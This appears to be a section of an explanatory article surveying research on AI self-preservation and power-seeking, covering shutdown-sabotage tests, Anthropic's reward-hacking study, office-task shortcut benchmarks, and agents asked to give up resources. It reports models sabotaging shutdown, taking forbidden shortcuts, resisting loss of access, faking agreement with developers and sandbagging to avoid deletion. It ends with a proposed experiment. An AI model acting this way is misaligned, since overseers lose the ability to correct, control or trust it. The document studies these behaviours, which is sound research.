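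Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own. They concluded that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and that the test was too sensitive to wording to show whether the models also had a mild preference for survival.

One reader objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, clear instructions only gave the models a stronger reason to allow shutdown, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might be useful. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a "narrow" form, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interfere with the current task, from a "general" form, in which training produces a tendency to survive whenever possible. The narrow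 form could explain all the results.

The distinction matches the test for persistence. When the shutdown came after the task was finished, staying on no longer helped, and every model complied. Palisade's researchers hadn't claimed to find a survival instinct, and both sides agree that much of the behaviour comes from something like a drive to complete the task. The experiments therefore give good evidence that some models will seek control over a shutdown they have been told to allow, but not that they do so across unrelated tasks or for the sake of staying on.

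Planning and wording both clearly contributed, and habit may have too. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade's researchers suggested the behaviour might come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. Such training could teach a model a habit of getting round whatever stands between it and an answer, including a shutdown message, without teaching it to preserve itself.

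Some of the models may also have mistaken the shutdown for part of a puzzle. When Gemini wasn't instructed in advance to comply, this possibility appeared in its reasoning in a third of the cases in which it didn't comply. With the instruction, Gemini failed to comply less often, but the possibility appeared in 89 percent of those cases.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in very different ways. The researchers gave the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where cheating earned rewards. Earning the reward without doing the work is called reward hacking. As the model learned to do this, it also became more likely to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage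 AI safety research, although it was never rewarded for any of these.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such research, explains how a shortcut could become a broad habit. A model that repeatedly exploits flaws in how its work is judged may learn to pursue whatever the judge will reward, and then do so in new tasks.

Another of Anthropic's results suggests that imitation mattered too. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear. If training had simply strengthened rewarded actions as habits, telling the model this should have made little difference. Human writing links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that cheats against its instructions may also imitate the other ways cheats behave. Permission would prevent this because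 the model would no longer be acting like someone who breaks the rules.

Compared with the shutdown tests, this experiment provides better evidence that unrequested behaviour can spread to unrelated tasks. But sabotage and false agreement are not the same as gathering resources or control, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would seek power it had no use for.

### Temptation during ordinary work

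Later researchers have tried to make tests more like ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, such as keeping an online service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an official method and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. For the budget task, the shortcut was taking credits from another team without approval.

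The researchers ran eight versions of every task, with three attempts by each model, or 1,680 attempts in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. Each version accounted for 210 attempts, and six of them show what mattered most:

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official method works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
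| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official method blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows amount to a test of whether the models still take the shortcut when it doesn't help, much like making the sugar pellets worthless for Adams's rats. With permission held constant, the models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and only once when it didn't. A strong habit of taking credits or control would have produced more than one case. The models seem to have been planning for the task at hand. A review of the records confirmed 83 cases of a shortcut aimed at the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official method first.

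Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent of the shortcuts, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. A further experiment tested the Gemini models on those three tasks with the official method blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. So their plans were sensitive to rules, though a reminder didn't always stop them. However, the tasks were short, and the blocked version offered no other way to succeed.

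*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents take more than their task needs. Seven models did a total of 2,800 tasks on a Linux computer, such as setting up a secure connection or creating a user account. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40, or 1.4 percent. When the researchers told a model to acquire privileges and ignore attempts to stop it, the judge flagged every run, so the test could detect obvious cases.

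The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 percent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. It often started on the next task in its queue before anyone assigned it, sometimes guessing the instructions from the title. Azarm and colleagues think some of this was confusion rather than strategy. Across all the models, power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, occurring in 8.7 percent of tasks that needed 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent of those that needed five or fewer. Models may take more control when they get stuck, or longer tasks may give them more chances to make mistakes.

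Some of the models' behaviour is hard to classify. When the researchers threatened to terminate any model that passed fewer than 70 percent of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 went back and fixed earlier failures, and openly gave its reason. This counted as self-preservation, but people don't usually call a worker power-hungry for improving her work to keep her job. The same model also rejected most of the alerts that told it to abandon a task. The alerts came as ordinary user messages, and the model took them for a trick. Azarm and colleagues sensibly recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking, since an agent that obeyed anyone with plausible credentials would also be unsafe.

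The test measures unrequested power-seeking directly, but only in computer administration. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that overestimates what a task needs from one that wants more power regardless of the task. Several of the models tested are now well behind the best available. Tasks lasting days or weeks might also give such behaviour more time to appear, according to the paper.

### Agents asked to give something up

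Self-preservation is much more common when agents have to make decisions about themselves. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several current ones, in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person asked an agent for a decision that could lead to the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 percent of the episodes where they did, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

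Agents resisted most often, 69 percent of the time, when they had to give up access or computing power. All 15 models resisted at least sometimes, and 13 of them did so at least as often as in any other kind of decision. This is the strongest current evidence that agents will hold on to resources nobody told them to keep. But keeping resources is different from gathering them, and the researchers had made the original scenarios as tempting as they could, for instance by making the consequences for the agent severe.

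The definition of self-preservation is also broad. It includes protesting and then complying, as well as returning the decision about the agent's future to the human who had delegated it. Returning the decision accounts for 43 percent of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a delay but accept that it can be reasonable, and it is hardly an attempt to seize control.

Rates ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. If greater ability reliably brought a stronger drive to survive, the more capable model in each pair would have had the higher rate.

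To find out what the agents were protecting, the researchers wrote pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would be harmed. When a high score on a knowledge test would lead to an agent's deletion, it deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 percent of episodes, compared with 5 percent when the score had no such consequence. The instructions don't explain the difference, because the agent was told to take the same test in both cases. Either planning to survive or playing the part of a machine that fears death could explain it.

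Other comparisons suggest that agents resist out of concern for the work or for other people. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when its memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 percent) as when it would remove them (51 percent). Self-preservation can't explain why they resisted the removal of a tool.

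Imitation could produce much the same behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on single replies that argue against shutdown because it would lose unfinished work and accumulated knowledge. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer, interactive scenarios on topics such as replacement and deactivation. The version trained on rewritten replies showed the strongest self-preservation. Example texts can therefore teach a model to defend its existence without any reward for surviving. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers, who found models protecting other models, similarly suggested that the models may have been following patterns in human writing, where people try to save those they care about.

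None of these experiments shows all three marks in the same agent. The key collector persisted but played only one game, while the agents in realistic work usually sought resources or control only as long as it helped them finish.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers would have to control an agent's training as well as its test to separate the effects of habit, planning, imitation and wording. They could train several copies of one model on a wide range of tasks, such as writing programs, planning deliveries and analysing data. Half the copies would start each task with too little computing power and do better if they asked for more. The other half would start with enough, so asking for more would never help them.

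Within each half, some copies would also be trained on stories about machines that hoard computers, and the rest on stories of the same length about other subjects. Every model has already been trained on some science fiction, so this comparison would measure only the effect of adding more.

All the copies would then take on unfamiliar tasks, such as running a shop or organizing a school timetable, and could request spare computers. The extra computers would help in some tasks and plainly make no difference in others. The researchers would write several versions of each task, some with clear priorities and some with vague ones, and no version would mention acquiring anything.

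Suppose, with invented figures, that the copies trained without the hoarding stories asked for extra computers at these rates when the instructions were clear:

| Training | Extra computers help | Extra computers are useless |
|---|---|---|
| Asking earned rewards | 30% | 12% |
| Asking never earned rewards | 18% | 0% |

Usefulness adds 18 percentage points in both rows, which is the effect of planning, and a history of rewards adds 12 points in both columns, which is the effect of habit. The 12 percent in the top right would be evidence of a broad instrumental drive because, in unfamiliar tasks, those agents sought useless resources that nobody had requested. If the copies that had read about hoarding machines asked more often, the difference would be due to imitation, and any increase from vague instructions would be due to wording.

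Real results would probably be less tidy. Training that rewarded asking might also make agents better at noticing when computers would help. The gap between the two rows would then be wider in the first column than in the second, and habit alone could not explain the extra difference.

The researchers could then add training tasks in which spare computers were useless, starting with 2 percent of the total, the share that was enough to change the agent that had ignored the coin. If this also removed the language model's habit, developers could prevent such a habit by changing a small share of the training tasks. If the habit remained after thousands of these tasks, the model would resemble a miser much more than the key collector did.
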